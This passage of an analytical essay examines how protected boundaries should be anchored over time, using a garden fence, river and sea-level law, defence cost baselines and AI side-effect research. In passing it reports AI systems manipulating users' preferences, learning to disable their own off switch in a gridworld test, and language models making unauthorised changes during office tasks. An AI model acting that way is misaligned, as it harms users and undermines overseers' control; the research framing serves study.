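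Anchoring to the earlier self means scoring every step by the preferences the person had at the start. That protects Bob if he starts out uninterested in conspiracies. But if he already believes in them, the AI keeps him that way and draws him back in if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Asking Bob for consent again at intervals may not help, since by then he might sincerely renew it.

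The earlier self's preferences can also justify influence. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek has a strong ambition to be a poet and doesn't care whether it makes him happy. An AI that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him at it, even though he dislikes the life once he is a poet and rates every further step at −10.

Carroll and colleagues tried two versions of uninfluenced consent. One scores each step by the preferences the person would have had if the AI had done nothing. This avoids lock-in but doesn't help Derek, who would have gone on wanting to be a poet. It also gives the AI no credit for helping people reach better preferences than they would have reached alone, which is the job of a therapist or teacher. The stricter version forbids the AI to alter the course of the person's preferences at all. In most of their examples, the only policy it recommends is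 to do nothing.

The other choices have similar faults. If the person's final preferences decide everything, the AI can do anything as long as it wins her over in the end. The most cautious rule allows a policy only if every self the person could become would find it at least as good as inaction, which in Bob's case again leaves only inaction.

Carroll and colleagues also found that they could turn an example's influence from sinister to welcome by changing the story and keeping the mathematics the same. This is probably their most important result for a consent ledger, because it means that a rule based only on the size and order of the changes can't distinguish an AI that talks someone into an obsession from one that talks her out of it. Their examples are deliberately tiny and involve no real people, but they are enough to show that such a rule can fail.

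### Recent replies

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, answer Carroll and colleagues by combining several requirements. A system may influence people's preferences, but only within limits. It may not increase the factual errors behind those preferences, and the person must still endorse the result at the end. The limits use a comparison policy $\pi_0$, which might be to do nothing. Let $\Delta_t$ be the distance between the person's expected preferences at time $t$ under the system's policy and under $\pi_0$. The requirements are then

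$$\Delta_t \le \delta_{\max} \ \text{ for every } t, \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T} \Delta_t \le B.$$

Kanwal and Tran describe the first formula as a limit on the speed of change, but they define $\Delta_t$ as the whole gap that has opened by time $t$, not just the latest step. If we measure the gap in decisions handed over and set $\delta_{\max}$ at 10, the assistant has to stop at ten decisions, whether it took over one a week or one a year. The formula therefore protects better against small steps than its description suggests.

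The second limit is odder because a single early change can eventually use it up. Suppose the assistant takes over one decision in the first week and never asks for another. The gap stays at 1 and adds 1 to the total every week, so a budget of 100 is gone after 100 weeks. A designer could fix this by counting only new changes.

Requiring final endorsement is weak by itself, since an assistant that has won the woman over will pass. The limits on influence are meant to stop it from winning her over too completely. But they depend on $\pi_0$, and Kanwal and Tran admit that doing nothing is a poor comparison when someone's preferences are already changing in a harmful direction, as with addiction. Their paper is a sketch without experiments and leaves the distance measure, the limits and the comparison policy open. They accept that somebody has to make moral choices about influence, and their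 proposal is mainly a way to write those choices down.

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems tied closely to users' historical preferences will fit the world less well as it changes. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) separates legitimate changes of moral preference, which an AI should follow, from illegitimate ones, which it may ignore. If people change their answers after thinking a case through, the later answers deserve more weight, but a change that comes from overlooking some of the information may deserve none. Designers have to understand the mechanism behind a change to tell which kind it is.

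This suggests that the evidence required for a consent ledger should depend on how the change affects the person's judgement. Selling a strip of garden doesn't make the owner worse at deciding whether to sell another, so her present consent is normally enough. With the assistant, a rule-maker could require the user's present consent and check it against any instruction she left in advance. If the two conflict, the next transfer waits while she spends some time without the assistant, and then she decides. This gives her the final say but makes it harder for the company to get her agreement by wearing her down. The break would fail if the assistant's effects outlasted it, so the rule should require it early, while she can still manage alone.

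### Growing up

A consent ledger can't account for childhood, because children grow up without agreeing to it. A five-year-old girl's parents choose her school, her doctor and most of her meals, and they read any letters that come for her. She might make 5 of the 100 decisions in her week. If we anchor her boundary at that age and never update it, her mother can still be making the other 95 when the daughter is 30, and the distance from the anchor will be zero.

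The same anchor would treat much of her education as encroachment, because school changes a child's mind every day and at five she can't validly consent to most of it. Comparing her with an uninfluenced version of herself makes no sense either, because a child nobody influenced would not learn to speak. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the right comparison for an educational system may be a human tutor. This is more sensible, but someone still has to decide what a good tutor would teach.

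We could instead judge a change by whether the person approves of it later. Most adults are glad that somebody made them learn to read. But adults raised on propaganda may also be glad of their upbringing, so later approval can't be the only test.

A better solution is probably to fix a schedule instead of a state. Let $g(a)$ describe what a person of age $a$ should control, and require

$$d(X_t, g(a_t)) \le \delta,$$

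where $a_t$ is her age at time $t$. At 5 the schedule might give her a say over her clothes and games, at 12 some privacy for her letters, and at 18 nearly everything. It keeps the main advantage of a fixed anchor if the rule-maker writes it before anyone knows whom it will favour. A parent can't gain by keeping a daughter dependent, because the schedule rises whether or not he lets go.

Such a schedule will fit some children badly. A disabled child may need more help at 18 than the schedule allows for, and a gifted one may be ready for more freedom at 12. Societies differ on the right ages, and one that expected women to obey their fathers could write a schedule under which a daughter never gained control of her own money.

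A rule-maker could add a ratchet, so that once someone gains control of a decision, the anchor rises to include it and can fall only through the ledger. This would protect the girl who matures early. A girl whose parents never let her gain any control would still need the schedule. The ratchet also has to exclude gains taken from someone else's boundary, or a neighbour who moved a fence could claim the extra land as growth.

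## Changes that no one imposed

A schedule works for growing up because everyone knows years ahead when a child will turn 12 or 18, but nobody could have scheduled the landslip that took 30 cm of the garden in year 22. The landslip isn't an encroachment, because no actor caused it, and it doesn't belong in the consent ledger, because the owner didn't agree to it.

Yet the garden is now 30 cm from its anchor, three times the tolerance. Even if the neighbour has never touched the fence and the inspector accepts that the hill caused the change, the neighbour can no longer move the fence at all, because the slip has used up the whole tolerance. But if a stream left 30 cm of new soil along the garden, he could take all of it, and his encroachment would look like a repair because the width would return to exactly 20 m.

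An anchor can also go out of date while the boundary stays where it is. Suppose the description from year 0 protects the garden's well because the family drank from it, and mains water arrives in year 15. The rule still stops the neighbour from drilling a borehole that would lower the water in the well, but it doesn't stop him from planting a tree in front of the owner's new solar panels, since nobody had solar panels in year 0. A distance that covers several features has to give each one a weight. These weights can also go out of date, and updating them gives the neighbour another chance to gerrymander.

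### Agents who arrive later

A girl born in year 10 has no boundary in year 0, so $d(X_t, X_0)$ is undefined for her. Davidad's short statement that he aims to defend the boundaries of existing sentient beings does not settle this case. If "existing" means alive when the rule takes effect, she has no protection. If it means alive at any given moment, she is protected, but someone still has to choose the state her boundary is compared with.

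The obvious fix is to anchor each agent to its state at the time $s$ when it comes into existence, and require $d(X_t, X_s) \le \delta$ from then on. This works fairly well for bodies. A factory that poisons a pregnant woman could harm her daughter before the anchor date, but a rule-maker can again anchor to a healthy level instead.

It works much less well for territory. A newborn child owns no land, and a new country takes its land from an old one. If the old country's boundary stays anchored to its earlier state, the new country encroaches on it from the first day. The principle of *uti possidetis* determines where the new border runs, but the old country's protected territory still has to shrink on the same date, possibly without its consent.

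### Three states to compare with

AI researchers ran into a similar problem when they tried to stop systems from damaging things that their instructions didn't mention. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, studied systems that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. At each step they subtracted a penalty from the reward:

$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

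Here $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is the system's action, $s'_t$ is the comparison state, which they call the baseline, and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. They preferred a penalty to a ban because a ban on irreversible changes would stop a system from breaking eggs for an omelette even when someone wanted one. A boundary constraint is a ban, and it protects agents rather than the whole world, so only their findings about the choice of baseline apply to it.

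Write $X_t^{(k)}$ for the state that the boundary would have at time $t$ if the system had acted as it did up to time $k$ and then done nothing. The three baselines, applied to a boundary, are:

- the *starting state*, $A_t = X_0$, which is the fixed anchor under another name;
- *inaction*, $A_t = X_t^{(0)}$, the state that would exist now if the system had never acted;
- *stepwise inaction*, $A_t = X_t^{(t-1)}$, the state that would exist now if the system had skipped only its latest action.

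In the next case, the neighbour moves the fence 2 cm every year as before, and the landslip happens in year 22. The table below shows the distances without the sale and the survey. The second row adds the simplest moving anchor for comparison.

| Anchor | Year 21 | Year 22 | Year 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | 42 cm | 74 cm | 90 cm |
| Last year's state | 2 cm | 32 cm | 2 cm |
| Inaction | 42 cm | 44 cm | 60 cm |
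| Stepwise inaction | 2 cm | 2 cm | 2 cm |

We would blame the neighbour for the landslip for ever if we compared against the starting state, and for one year if we compared against last year's state. Comparing against either kind of inaction leaves the landslip out, because it would have happened whatever he did. But only the inaction baseline gives the right total for what he took.

In this example, the inaction baseline amounts to a fixed anchor with a second ledger, which adjusts $X_0$ for changes that the neighbour didn't cause. We could combine it with the consent ledger. After subtracting the 1 m sold and the 0.3 m lost to the landslip, the anchor is $20 - 1 - 0.3 = 18.7$ m. The garden is 18.1 m wide in year 30, so the neighbour took 60 cm without consent.

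Natural changes are harder to record than sales. A sale leaves a contract, but recording a landslip as natural requires a judgement about what caused it, and a neighbour who had undermined the slope would call it an act of nature.

### Sushi and vases

Krakovna and colleagues tested the three baselines in gridworlds, small simulated boards where a system moves one square at a time. The tests are old and very simple, but they clearly isolate two faults.

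In the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who will eat it at the end of the belt. The system earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and the route takes the same number of steps whether it walks around the sushi or knocks it off the belt. On a scale where 1 is ideal and 0 means that the sushi never arrives, a system with no penalty scored 0.8. With the starting state as baseline, two of the three ways of measuring distance lowered the score to 0. Nobody can restore the starting state once the person eats the sushi, so the system learned to prevent the meal. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. The third measure had no influence because it was already at its maximum whatever the system did. Both inaction baselines scored close to 1.

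A system built to keep a child's body close to its state at age five would try to stop her milk teeth from falling out. This problem arises when a designer has a system minimize the distance from a fixed past state. It is less of an objection to using a fixed anchor in a boundary constraint, which forbids an actor to cause changes but doesn't require anyone to prevent them.

In the second test, a vase on the belt will break if it reaches the end. The system earns 50 points for lifting the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. With the inaction baseline, several versions of the system lifted the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt, where it broke. The vase would have broken if the system had never acted, so every step with an intact vase counted as a deviation from the baseline. This behavior, called *offsetting*, did not occur with the starting-state or stepwise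 inaction baselines.

Offsetting could matter for boundaries in the landslip case. Suppose the council pays an automated contractor to prop up the slope in year 21. Without the contractor, the garden would be 30 cm narrower from year 22 onwards. A contractor that minimised its distance from the inaction baseline would have a reason to collect its fee and then pull out the props. A rule-maker could prevent this by counting only lost width. A similar approach worked in the vase test, where versions that counted only permanent losses left the vase alone.

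Stepwise inaction was thus the only baseline that passed both tests with every measure of distance. Krakovna and colleagues averaged the results over 20 runs. For each penalty they tried eight values of $\beta$ and kept the one that best served the designer's real wishes, so a poor choice among those eight can't explain the failures. This selection also helped the successes, but a real designer couldn't make it, because those wishes are what the reward leaves out. The successes also relied on a perfect simulator to supply the outcome of doing nothing. An inspector in the garden has no such simulator and can only estimate where the fence would be if the neighbour had left it alone. The starting state has its faults, but people can measure it and write it down.

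The starting-state baseline also did better in a third test, in which the system could disable its own off switch. No version using that baseline disabled the switch, but the versions that used the inaction baseline and counted only losses did.

### What stepwise inaction forgets

Stepwise inaction avoids offsetting because it penalizes the system for each change only once, when the change happens. The next step starts from the new state, so a constraint with this baseline would permit every one of the neighbour's moves, just as a constraint based on last year's state does.

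A penalty is somewhat better than a constraint here. The neighbour would incur a penalty for 2 cm every year, 60 cm in all, and a large enough penalty might deter him. But once he has incurred it, he has no reason to give anything back.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an example of this from later work by Krakovna's group. A household robot opens the front door to go shopping, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the hall. Suppose the robot is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door, because the breakage is foreseeable. The penalty is then the same whether or not it closes the door behind it, so it has no reason to close the door, even though we want it to undo its own action in this case.

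Lindner and colleagues propose distinguishing good offsetting from bad by having a system undo what it did only as a means to its task, such as opening a door, and preserve what the task was meant to achieve, such as the rescued vase. By that standard, a neighbour who takes down a fence to let a digger through should put it back, and the contractor should leave the props in the slope. No baseline they examined can make this distinction. Krakovna's group had suggested allowing all offsetting and rewarding the system for as long as the result of its task lasts. Lindner and colleagues reply that many tasks have no clear finished state, and that a system rewarded for as long as it runs has a reason to avoid being switched off.

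Stepwise inaction can miss delayed effects. If the neighbour digs a trench in year 10 and it brings down the slope in year 22, skipping only his action of year 22 would change nothing, so the landslip is treated as natural. Krakovna and colleagues address this by simulating the future from the states reached with and without the latest action, then comparing the two. The landslip then counts against the neighbour in year 10, if someone can foresee it twelve years ahead. Under the ordinary inaction baseline, the inspector can wait until the slope falls and then look for the cause, which is usually easier.

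### When doing nothing does harm

Using either kind of inaction as a baseline assumes that a system which does nothing is harmless. Lindner and colleagues argue that this often fails for tasks that need continuous control. If a system is driving a car on a motorway, doing nothing probably means a crash. Stepwise inaction is especially prone to this problem because it compares each action with letting go of the wheel at that step, but ordinary inaction has the same problem if a human hands over the wheel while the car is moving. They argue from this example and did not test the claim. Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed that a system driving on a winding road would receive no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because doing nothing would have caused a crash that spilled it anyway.

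For boundaries, comparing an action with inaction can excuse worse harms than spilled coffee. If a surgeon stops halfway through an operation, the patient may bleed to death, so almost anything else she does leaves the patient better off than inaction would. Or suppose the neighbour runs a pump that keeps the slope dry, and the landslip would take 30 cm of the garden if he switched it off. He could keep the pump running, move the fence 20 cm into the garden, and correctly say that the owner still has 10 cm more than if he had done nothing.

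One remedy is to replace inaction with a policy that people know to be safe, such as following the road. Lindner and colleagues warn that designing such a policy takes expert knowledge and time, and consider it an open problem. Some professions have begun to define such policies for their own purposes. We could compare the surgeon's actions with what a competent surgeon would do next, and the neighbour's with those of a neighbour who runs the pump and leaves the fence alone.

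The inaction baseline also gets harder to work out as time passes. Lindner and colleagues point out that in many environments a small disturbance changes nearly everything later, so any action looks like a huge deviation. If the parents of the girl born in year 10 met because an AI system arranged a meeting, she doesn't exist in the world where the system never acted, and a crude measure would count her whole life as a side effect. Stepwise inaction handles her better because she already exists at the previous step. None of these papers tested a case in which a new agent appears.

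### Newer work on side effects

Research since 2025 does not seem to have compared the three baselines again. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the stepwise inaction baseline in a gridworld based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a drowning child. The system has to reach a goal, and vats block its path.

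In the simplest layout, with nobody in the vat, the penalty for side effects raised the share of vats left unbroken from about 4 per cent to over 99 per cent. When a person was trapped inside, a system without the penalty freed them 99 per cent of the time, apparently because the vat blocked the short route to the goal. With only the penalty, the rescue rate fell to 0.3 per cent. It rose to almost 100 per cent when Tong and colleagues added a reward for improving the trapped person's prospects. The system estimated those prospects from its own experience of getting stuck.

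A person who is already trapped stays trapped if the system does nothing, so leaving them there doesn't count as a deviation. The same applies to Davidad's prisoner, for whom a second layer of concrete makes no difference. A constraint against encroachment doesn't require rescues, but it shouldn't penalise them, and in this case protecting the vat conflicted with protecting the person.

Another approach is to check the system's actions instead of comparing states. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of 11 language models on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes that the user had authorised, then checked the record of the model's actions and flagged any change not on the list. Models made unauthorised changes in 15.2 per cent of the 2,211 runs, ranging from 5.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 25.9 per cent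 for Qwen 3.5 Plus. In 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the model also made an unauthorised change.

This check needs no baseline, and it could never detect a landslip, because a landslip is not anyone's action. It resembles a consent ledger combined with a complete log of every action, which is available for office software but not for a garden. The check also records only whether a change was authorised, not how much harm it did, and each run is far too short to show slow erosion.

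*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) still uses the idea of a world without the system to separate harm from benefit. Its baseline value is how good things would be, by the designer's own preferences, if nobody deployed the system. Any outcome worse than this is harmful. The paper measures how harmful by how far the system has pushed things towards a second reference value, roughly that of a world whose arrangement has nothing to do with what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase does harm, but very little by this measure.

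Measuring value instead of distance from the baseline would remove the contractor's reason to pull out the props, because a garden that doesn't slip is better than the baseline. But Marklund and colleagues' approach requires knowing what people prefer, and davidad turned to boundaries partly to avoid needing that knowledge.

### Rivers

Courts dealt with naturally shifting boundaries long before AI researchers did. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Nebraska v. Iowa* (1892) concerned a state border defined as the middle of the main channel of the Missouri River. The channel had moved a good deal since 1851, and in 1877 the river cut through the neck of a large bend near Omaha and formed a new bed. Both states claimed the land between the old and new beds.

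The Court applied two old rules. When a river shifts gradually, which is called accretion, the boundary moves with it. When the river suddenly abandons its bed, which is called avulsion, the boundary stays in the middle of the old channel, even if the channel is dry. So the border had followed the river's gradual shifts until 1877, then stopped at the old bend, and would stay there unless the river returned.

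The law on river boundaries does the reverse of what a rule against small steps requires. If a river creeps 2 cm a year, the boundary moves 60 cm in 30 years, but if the river jumps 60 cm overnight, the boundary stays where it was. A change counts as gradual if witnesses may notice from time to time that the bank has moved but couldn't see it moving, which is close to a definition of a sorites series.

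The judges and the authorities they quoted gave several reasons:

1. An owner on a riverbank may lose land by the same process that may give her land. She has no remedy for a loss, so she needn't answer for a gain.
2. A river is a convenient border. US Attorney General Cushing, advising on a dispute with Mexico, thought this convenience outweighed a loss too slow to notice at any moment. With a sudden change the loss is larger than the convenience.
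3. The eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel held that anyone who takes a river as a boundary acquires in advance the right to whatever soil it slowly adds. When one side loses and the other gains, he wrote, "nature alone produces this change".

Vattel's reason resembles consent given beforehand. The first reason depends on chance, since neither owner knows which way the river will go. Neither reason applies to a neighbour who moves a fence, because he chooses the direction, he always gains, and the owner never accepted the risk. So the two rules are compatible if the inspector knows the cause of a change. Gradual natural changes then update the anchor, but gradual human ones don't. A rule-maker would also have to exclude changes that a neighbour causes by piling stones in the stream to steer it.

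The symmetry isn't perfect even for rivers, because a current can erode the same bank for decades. Iowa and Nebraska disputed whether the rule suited the Missouri, where large pieces of bank sometimes fell in at once. The Court held that it did, because the fallen bank broke up into particles and the soil settled slowly elsewhere, so nobody could say which owner's land had gone where. When a river suddenly changes course, people can usually still find the old bed, which is a practical argument for fixing the anchor whenever a record of the old state survives.

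If we apply the river rules to the garden, the landslip counts as sudden, so the owner would keep her title to the full 20 m, including the 30 cm where the ground is gone. She would have the right to rebuild the bank, and the neighbour could not claim the gap, although owning missing ground sounds absurd.

### Coastlines

Many governments have argued that maritime limits should stay where they are as rising seas gradually move coasts, although the analogy with rivers suggests that the limits should move too. Under the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, a country measures its maritime zones from "baselines", here meaning lines along its coast. An inhabited island far from other land can give its government control of fishing in a zone of about 430,000 square kilometres. If the baselines retreat as the water rises, the zone's outer limits may retreat too, and if the island disappears,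 the whole zone might be lost.

The convention has no explicit rule for what should happen when the sea rises. *Sea-level Rise and Maritime Boundaries* traces how governments' views on this gap developed at the United Nations between 2018 and 2024. In 2021 the Pacific Islands Forum declared that its members' zones would not shrink, and a group of African, Caribbean and Pacific states supported the declaration a year later. The Bahamas and Australia were among the countries that argued for stable limits before the International Court of Justice, according to Verfassungsblog, a blog on public law.

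In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that the convention does not require countries to update their properly established charts or lists of coordinates because of rising seas. It found no provision requiring updates, and it considered the widely shared view of governments relevant to interpreting the convention.

In effect, this lets a country keep a fixed anchor. The opinion removes the duty to update charts but doesn't forbid updating them, so a country could presumably keep its old chart if its coast shrinks and publish a new one if its coast grows. The protection also depends on having published charts. A government that hasn't yet drawn and published them has good reason to do so soon, and may already have to measure from a coast that has retreated.

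Treating coasts and rivers differently makes some sense. A river that takes soil from one bank tends to leave it on another, so the owners share the risk. Rising seas move most low coastlines inland, and the island states that can lose the most include some that contributed little to the warming and never accepted that risk in exchange for a chance of gain.

Rising seas also show a weakness of the inaction baseline, which compares the outcome with what would have happened if one actor had done nothing. Suppose 200 emitters each raise the sea by half a centimetre, and the tolerance is 10 cm. Each emitter's effect is well within the tolerance, but together they raise the sea by a metre. Measuring from a fixed anchor captures the full metre, but it can't determine each emitter's share of the blame.

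Fixing a chart also does not stop the sea from covering an island. Some governments told the Court that a country should remain a country even if it lost all its territory. The judges answered cautiously that the disappearance of one of a state's constituent elements "would not necessarily entail the loss of its statehood".

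## Resetting the anchor at intervals

A government can go on using an old chart after its coast has moved, but a rule-maker who keeps an old anchor for long enough will be protecting a well that nobody drinks from. Re-baselining means replacing the anchor with a newer state at set times or on set conditions. For the garden, the council might follow a five-year cycle:

1. Survey the fence and adopt the result as the anchor.
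2. For five years, compare the fence with that anchor.
3. Survey the fence again and adopt the new result.

The anchor is fixed within each period and moves between periods, so the council hopes to get some of the benefits of both types.

### How simple resets bring erosion back

By year 5 the neighbour has moved the fence 10 cm, which is still within the tolerance. The council then adopts the new position, and the distance returns to zero. The same thing happens in years 10, 15, 20 and 25. After 30 years the owner has lost 60 cm without any inspector finding a violation.

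Simple resets only limit the speed of encroachment, here to an average of 2 cm a year. A neighbour who took 3 cm a year would break the rule in year 4, having taken 12 cm. Ten-year periods would halve the permitted speed, but the council would have to use an outdated anchor for twice as long.

The US Department of Defense ran into this problem with the cost of weapons. It sets a baseline for each major programme and replaces it when the original goals become unachievable. GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2005), a report by the office that audits government spending for Congress, found that each replacement set the measured cost growth back to zero. For the F/A-22 fighter, the department reported that the cost per aircraft had fallen by 0.33 per cent in the four months since the latest baseline, but not that it had risen by 72 per cent in the 143 months since the first full one. For the Javelin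 anti-tank missile, the two figures were 4 and 208 per cent. Of the 81 programmes the department reported on in 2003, 49 had been through more than one reset.

GAO didn't object to the resets, because a target that everyone knows can't be met is of little use to managers. But Congress was judging the programmes by a baseline meant for managing them. GAO recommended reporting costs against both the first full estimate and the current baseline and, after a reset, against the previous baseline too.

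Congress then changed the law requiring the department to report large overruns. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*, the department must now report a programme whose unit cost rises 15 per cent above its current baseline or 30 per cent above its original one. A council could copy this by allowing the fence to move up to 10 cm from the current anchor and 20 cm from its position in year 0. The neighbour would then break the second limit in year 11, when the fence reached 22 cm.

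### Adding a bridge test

A bridge test compares the proposed new anchor with the old one, and the council may replace the old one only if the two are close enough. Write $A^{(k)}$ for the anchor after $k$ replacements, so that $A^{(0)} = X_0$, and let $\rho_k$ be the limit for the bridge from $A^{(k)}$ to the next anchor:

$$d(A^{(k+1)}, A^{(k)}) \le \rho_k.$$

If the council has replaced the anchor $K$ times, adding up the steps, as with single moves of the fence, gives

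$$d(X_t, A^{(0)}) \le d(X_t, A^{(K)}) + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} d(A^{(k+1)}, A^{(k)}) \le \delta + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \rho_k.$$

With a bridge limit of 2 cm and five replacements, the fence can be at most $10 + 5 \times 2 = 20$ cm from where it started, compared with 60 cm without bridges.

The neighbour doesn't get that far. In year 5 the new survey is 10 cm from the old anchor, so it fails the first bridge and the old anchor stays. His next move breaks the rule. A more patient neighbour could take 2 cm in each of the first five periods and 10 cm in the sixth, reaching exactly 20 cm in year 30.

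The bound still grows by 2 cm with every replacement. The council could stop this by halving the bridge limit each time, to 1 cm, then 0.5 cm and so on. The bridges would then add at most 4 cm in total, so the fence would always stay within 14 cm of its original place. But the seventh bridge would have a limit of 0.3 mm, which no surveyor could check on a wooden fence, so in practice the council would have stopped resetting.

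A 2 cm limit on the difference between the old and new anchors would also block the honest changes that make resets useful, such as the sale of the 1 m strip. The council must therefore adjust the old anchor for recorded sales and natural losses before comparing it with the new survey. If the neighbour had never touched the fence, the garden's width in the year 25 records would be 18.7 m, and any survey result between 18.68 and 18.72 m would pass. Inspectors could then measure from one recent survey instead of working through 25 years of entries. The council should still keep the entries, in case someone later discovers that the sale was a fraud.

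### Lonkar's theorem

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, proves a bound of this form for AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, memory or tools. A series of local improvements can hide a decline relative to an earlier version. Lonkar's procedure therefore accepts an update only if it improves on the current version in at least one main objective and leaves no protected ability more than a set amount below its level in a fixed reference version. Before replacing the reference, operators must compare the new one with the old one in a bridge test.

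Let $Q(A)$ be version $A$'s average score on a protected ability, $\epsilon_K$ the loss allowed against the current reference, and $\rho_k$ the loss allowed at each bridge. Then

$$Q(A) - Q(A^{(0)}) \ge -\Big(\epsilon_K + \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \rho_k\Big).$$

The proof adds up the permitted losses from one reference to the next, and the scores of the references in between cancel out. Unlike the garden bound, this bound limits only losses, so it doesn't restrict how much the agent can improve.

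The other difference is that the operators can't measure an agent's true average score directly and have to estimate it from a sample. The new reference passes only if a deliberately pessimistic estimate is still within the limit. The theorem holds for the whole series of tests with a probability the operators choose, such as 95 per cent. To ensure this, Lonkar gives each later test a smaller share of the permitted error and never restarts the count, even after a rejection. Later tests therefore need more observations. In one worked example, the first test needs about 85,000 for each ability or objective, and the hundredth about 232,000.

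The theorem also assumes that the operators set the limits in advance, use fresh samples for each test, and have a sound scoring method. Every bridge must use the same measure and range of tasks, or the losses can't simply be added. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) describes a similar limit in earlier methods for medical software, which control errors only if the data distribution stays the same.

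This last assumption is awkward for boundaries, because an outdated description is one of the main reasons to reset an anchor. If the council measured the garden's width until year 15 and its sunlight afterwards, it couldn't add lost centimetres to lost hours of sun. It could instead keep testing the width and give sunlight a separate anchor dated year 15. The bound on the width would still hold, but the council wouldn't count sunlight lost before year 15.

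Lonkar's simulations test the correction for an evaluator that is too generous. They don't include a change of reference, and Lonkar did not test the procedure on a real agent. When the evaluator overstated each update's gain by 0.25, on scores from 0 to 1, an uncorrected rule accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series, while the corrected rule accepted none. But when the correction relied on an unrepresentative sample, in which the evaluator seemed to overstate gains by only 0.05, the corrected rule accepted at least one harmful update in all 3,000 series. A council whose surveyor had become lenient could likewise approve one bridge after another while the garden shrank.

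### Comparing with every earlier anchor

Statisticians have simulated something closer to repeated resets. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied how a regulator might approve updates to diagnostic software. They were worried about bio-creep, a problem known from drug trials, in which each new treatment is almost as good as the last, so quality slowly declines.

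Their simulated software had two scores: the share of ill patients it detected and the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared. An update could lower one score by up to 5 percentage points if it raised the other. In the first simulation, each proposed update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the score that fell alternated from one update to the next. A policy that compared each update with the last approved version let both scores fall well below their starting values. Policies that compared it with every version approved so far limited the decline.

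In the second simulation, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then alternated between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better. This time the policy that compared updates only with the first version did worst, hardly better than approving everything. Presumably the first version had become too easy to beat.

Feng and colleagues weren't writing about boundaries, but a council could copy the more successful policies by requiring each new anchor to be within 2 cm of every earlier one. The table compares this rule with the others, assuming a 10 cm tolerance and an option to reset the anchor every five years.

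| Rule | Most the fence can move in 30 years | In 100 years | Neighbour's first violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple resets | 60 cm | 200 cm | None |
| Simple resets, with a 20 cm limit from year 0 | 20 cm | 20 cm | Year 11 |
| 2 cm bridge to the last anchor | 20 cm | 48 cm | Year 6 |
| 2 cm bridge to every earlier anchor | 12 cm | 12 cm | Year 6 |
| No resets | 10 cm | 10 cm | Year 6 |

The three rules whose limits don't grow over time all include the year 0 fence in the comparison. For a fence, a reset under the fourth rule adds little beyond a new survey. Resets would be more useful for something that is supposed to grow, such as a child's control over her own life. If the comparison counted only losses, they would act as a ratchet, protecting the control she had gained so far.

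### Who decides, and when

The Department of Defense's practice also shows how a badly chosen trigger can defeat the purpose of a limit. The department replaced baselines when a programme's requirements or phase changed, but also when costs had overrun by more than a certain amount. In the garden example, the council would hold a new survey whenever the fence had moved more than 10 cm, so the neighbour's violation would itself lead to the fence's new position becoming legal. A breach should lead to a repair, or at least a ruling, before anyone considers a new anchor.

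Dates fixed in advance avoid this problem, but an encroacher can plan around them. With simple resets, the neighbour could take 10 cm the day before a survey and another 10 cm the day after. A bridge test would catch the first move, but it measures the fence only on the day of the survey. He could take 10 cm just afterwards, grow vegetables on the strip for nearly five years, and return 8 cm the week before the next survey. He would then pass the test and could start again. The council could prevent this by not announcing the exact day, or by basing the bridge test on the worst reading from the whole period.

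If events trigger the resets, the neighbour may be able to cause one. For example, if the council adopts the current fence as the anchor after every sale, the neighbour could offer the owner a generous price for a strip 1 cm wide whenever he is close to the limit.

Who approves the reset and when the protected party hears of it also matter. A defence official approved each new baseline, and no law required the department to tell Congress. A new baseline for the DD(X) destroyer took effect in April 2002, but Congress didn't receive the report on it until April 2003, after it had passed that year's defence budget. GAO recommended telling Congress as soon as officials approved a reset. A garden's owner should hear of a reset beforehand, while she can still object.

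Officials could also influence what counted as growth. When the order for Comanche helicopters fell from 1,213 to 650, the cost of each rose by 62 per cent. The department left out the part it attributed to the smaller order and reported a rise of 18 per cent, below the 25 per cent at which the defence secretary would have had to justify the programme to Congress. (A table in GAO's report gives 23 per cent.) There was a case for this, since a smaller order does raise the cost of each helicopter. It resembles leaving a landslip out of the neighbour's total, except that the smaller order was a decision rather than a natural event.

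If someone else has to approve resets, an encroacher may have influence over them too. *Federalist* No. 49 (1788), an essay by either Alexander Hamilton or James Madison, discusses a plan to call conventions when one branch of government encroached on another. It warns that the legislature, the branch most likely to encroach, would also have the most friends and relations among the voters. A village meeting might similarly side with a popular neighbour. It would be safer to require approval from both an independent surveyor and the owner. The owner's agreement alone isn't enough if the encroacher has worn down her judgement, as an assistant might.

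### Should an anchor expire by itself?

If nobody approves a new anchor, the old one either continues or lapses. Thomas Jefferson argued for lapsing in the case of laws. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, written in September 1789 as France was preparing a constitution, he asked whether one generation may bind the next. He thought it self-evident that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that the dead have no rights over it, and that each generation may use it and enjoy what it produces but may not load it with debts for the next.

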